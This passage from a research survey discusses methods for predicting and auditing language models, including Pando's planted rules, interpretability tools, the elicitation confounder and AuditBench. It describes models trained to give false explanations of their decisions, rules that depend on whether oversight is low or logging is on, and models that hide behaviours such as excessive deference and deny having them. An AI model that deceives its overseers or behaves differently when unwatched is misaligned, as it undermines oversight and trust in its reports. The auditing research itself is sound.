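A curve can also rise because the explainer is learning the task from the target's past answers. To check for this, researchers can draw a second curve using another model's answers as the evidence. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% with the target's answers and from 60% to 70% with the other model's, only five of the 15 points are specific to the target. Researchers should also hide the target's name, since the explainer's training data may have included text about that model.

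Even a steep curve doesn't show privileged access, which takes an explainer swap to test.

### Machine Theory of Mind

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) trained a neural network to predict the behaviour of simple agents that moved around a grid of walls and coloured objects. The network condensed each agent's past behaviour into a short list of numbers, which it used to predict what the agent would do in a new grid. The paper distinguishes the network's general theory of mind, which covers what all the agents have in common, from its agent-specific theory of mind, which it forms from one agent's past behaviour.

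In one experiment, the network received one move from each of up to ten earlier grids. With no past moves, it still predicted better than chance, because it had learned that agents move away from corners and take the only object they can reach. But it could not tell which object a particular agent preferred. Its predictions improved as it received more moves and could infer the agent's preference. When an agent could reach only one object, its preference made no difference, so a correct prediction in those cases was no evidence that the network had modelled the agent.

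### Predicting a new model from 100 questions

A similar approach works to some extent for language models. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) trained a generic assessor on earlier models' records to predict whether a new model will answer a question correctly. The assessor receives a numerical description of the question and the new model's results on about 100 reference questions. The description that most often worked best was the question's similarity to each reference question, which lets the assessor learn whether the new model fails on similar questions.

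The researchers tested it on two collections of questions. One had results for 30 models from several developers, and they held out the Claude and Llama models. The other covered 14 OpenAI models, and they held out every version of GPT-4. They also tested two baselines with less and more evidence about the new model. The first pooled the earlier models' results and had no information about the new model. The second, the specific assessor, trained on the new model's results on thousands of questions. A third baseline used only the new model's 100 or so results.

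On familiar kinds of question, the generic assessor nearly always matched or beat both the pooled predictor and the predictor that used only the new model's reference results. The specific assessor did better than the generic one, usually by a small margin. So the 100 reference results seem to give the assessor some information about the new model, and thousands more add relatively little.

However, the assessor may be using the reference results only to judge how strong a model is overall, which could help it predict failures because strong and weak models may fail on different kinds of question. Researchers could test this by replacing the new model's reference results with those of another model that got the same number right. If the predictions were just as accurate, the assessor would need to know only the new model's overall strength.

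When the test questions came from different datasets, such as arithmetic or legal reasoning, predictions were generally worse and no method was consistently best. On four of these seven tests, at least one simpler baseline beat the generic assessor. The specific assessor also sometimes did poorly, despite its much larger record of the target. A record of the target seems to help mainly with questions like those in the record.

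### PredictaBoard

In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained separate assessors for 41 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used four ways of turning a question into numbers and three kinds of classifier, which gave 492 combinations of model and assessor. Most assessors ranked the target's successes above its failures about as often as chance would, and only a few reached an AUC near 0.7. Performance was lower on another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

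These assessors take only the question as input. All their information about the target comes from the results they trained on, so they can learn that it is weak in law but can't detect whether it has recalled a particular fact. They are also likely to make nearly the same prediction for two questions with similar meanings, even if the target answers only one correctly. An assessor that reads activations might do better, so poor results from these assessors don't show that the targets are unpredictable.

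Good results wouldn't show that an assessor had modelled its target either, because it can use the same question-side shortcuts as Seo and colleagues' classifier. The researchers have results for 41 models, so they could check this with a target swap.

PredictaBoard's main measure is less useful for this purpose. It is the share of questions a user could let the model answer while keeping errors below a chosen limit, such as 20%. A very accurate model can score well on this even if its assessor's predictions contain no information about that model. The leading combinations of model and assessor all used models in the top quarter for accuracy.

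### Arbitrary rules in Pando

Another way to prevent guessing is to give the target a rule that nobody could work out from the task. In the secret-word tests described earlier, the rule involved a single word. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

Each copy learned to answer yes or no to questions such as whether to buy a car, given ten facts such as its price, colour and horsepower. For each copy, the researchers drew a random decision rule that depended on one to four of these facts. They trained the copy on 100,000 examples and kept it only if it followed the rule more than 95% of the time. Because the rule was random, knowing which cars people like to buy does not help predict the copy's answers. A predictor that always gave the more common answer among ten examples was right about 48% of the time.

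A third of the models learned only to answer. Another third also learned to give a true explanation, such as "yes, because oversight = Low and risk > 70" in a scenario about breaking a safety policy. The rest learned to give a false explanation based on facts their rule did not use.

The researchers varied the explanations because of a problem they call the elicitation confounder. If a target will reveal its rule when prompted, a tool that reads its internals may seem to have discovered something that an auditor could have learned by asking. They express this as a limit on how much a tool can help:

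0 ≤ Acc\*(D,V,W) − Acc\*(D,V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D,V,X))

Here D is the record of the target's answers, V is its explanation and W is the tool's output. X is a new input and Y is the target's answer to it. Acc\* is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. I is how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If I is zero, the tool can't improve on the best possible prediction from D, V and X.

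The limit allows a fairly large gain even when I is small. An I of 0.005 nats (the result of a fair coin toss carries 0.69) would allow a gain of up to five percentage points. The limit also applies only to ideal predictors. A real predictor might benefit from a tool that puts information it already had into a more usable form.

### Results with true, false and missing explanations

Zhong and colleagues tested each method by giving GPT-5.1 ten inputs, the target's answers, and the method's output for those inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote down the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other inputs. The researchers obtained the target's explanation by starting its reply with its answer and the word "because" and letting it continue.

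The table shows how often the predictions matched the target's answers.

| Information added to the ten answers | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Target's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
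| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Nothing, but a program searches for matching rules | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Gradients measure how sensitive the target's preference for yes or no is to each part of the input. Relevance patching refines this method. The logit lens shows which output words each layer's activations would make most likely. Circuit tracing maps how features inside the network influence one another and the answer.

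The models with true explanations illustrate why the elicitation confounder matters. Relevance patching improved predictions of these models by 6.4 points, but letting the target explain itself improved predictions by 8.8 points, so the gain from relevance patching does not by itself show that the method reads the models' internals.

With false explanations, the target's account lowered accuracy by about two points, while relevance patching raised it by 3.7. When models had no explanation training, relevance patching raised accuracy by 4.7 points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing did not reliably help in any condition.

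The last row of the table complicates the case for gradients. It comes from a program that generated many random decision trees, kept those consistent with the ten answers and took a majority vote. The program used no information from inside the target, yet it did about as well as gradients and came within 0.2 points of relevance patching on the models with false explanations. It had an advantage because it considered only decision trees, which was the correct form for the rule. Still, the ten answers contained more information than GPT-5.1 extracted from them, so an explainer might get much of the same gain by using the target's answers better.

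Relevance patching had a clearer advantage in identifying which facts the rule used. Its F1 score was 78.4 for models with no explanation training, compared with 68.0 for the search program and 61.6 for GPT-5.1 given only the ten answers. An auditor may care more about identifying these facts than about predicting every answer. For example, it could be enough to learn that a model's decisions depend on whether anyone is logging them.

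Relevance patching also helped less when the auditor saw more of the target's answers. With three answers, it improved accuracy by about ten points when explanations were missing or false, and this gain shrank as the number of answers rose to 50. For these simple rules, looking inside the target partly substituted for observing more of its behaviour. The auditor also couldn't choose the inputs, and changing one fact at a time might have revealed the rule without any internal access.

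### What the tools read

Zhong and colleagues also checked whether each tool responded to the target's rule or only to the input. They calculated how important each fact was according to the tool, then measured how much of the variation in importance depended on whether the fact was in the rule.

Whether a fact was in the model's rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores and 19% for ordinary gradients, but at most about 2% for the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which fact was being scored, such as colour or brand, regardless of the model's rule, so those scores mostly reflected the task.

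Zhong and colleagues report a similar result from a separate comparison of all ten facts. Relevance patching distinguished facts in the rule from the others with an average AUC of 0.90, while the sparse autoencoder scores were close to 0.5.

### Do planted rules resemble ordinary behaviour?

Zhong and colleagues argue that if interpretability methods struggle with such simple rules, they are unlikely to succeed in real audits. Their argument assumes that planted behaviours are easier to read than those that arise in ordinary training.

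*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides some evidence for this assumption. It examined 33 models with planted behaviours and found that comparing a model's activations before and after training often reveals what it was trained to do. The traces remained visible even when researchers compared the altered chat model with the base model from before its chat training. The study concludes that these traces are probably stronger than those left by ordinary training, because ordinary training combines many kinds of data and objectives.

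How easily tools can detect a planted behaviour depends heavily on how researchers planted it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits in small models, including a preference for Italian food and a tendency to mention submarines when discussing the military. They adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often under every method, but activation oracles and other tools still detected the habits much more easily under some methods than others. The habits were often harder to detect when the researchers mixed them into a model's original training data, which is probably closer to how habits normally arise.

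Pando may have a different problem. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found very few traces of the planted rules in 80 of its models. But these models had become worse at conversation, scoring about 86% as high as the original Gemma. Another language model could also tell their reasoning on maths problems from Gemma's about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

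The researchers then planted the same rules by training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which did less damage to the models. The logit lens tended to improve most on models that regained the most general ability. Its poor results in Pando may therefore partly reflect damage to the models, which weakens the argument that tools failing there would also fail in real audits. But this is only a correlation, and most other tools showed no clear relationship of this kind.

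Wang and colleagues also found that results for a single model can be unstable. They ran relevance patching five times on a target whose rule used three facts, and the inferred rules predicted its answers with accuracy ranging from 47% to 87%. Pando's averages over 240 models per condition are much more reliable than any one of these results.

Other planted behaviours look more like real problems. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and to deny having them when asked. Their most effective auditing tools used other models to write varied prompts for the target. Since these tools work by prompting, a successful audit is not necessarily evidence that reading activations helps.

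Wang and colleagues planted demographic biases in a model that answers medical questions, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Auditors using only prompts did better the more often the target mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79). The elicitation problem therefore also appears in models that nobody trained to explain themselves.

Realistic behaviours are also easier to guess. An auditor who knows that AI models tend to flatter users or show demographic bias might name the planted behaviour without learning much about the target. Pando's arbitrary rules prevent this, but are less like ordinary behaviour. One solution is to run the same audit on the original model, without the planted behaviour. If the auditor reports the behaviour there nearly as often, most of its apparent success comes from guessing.
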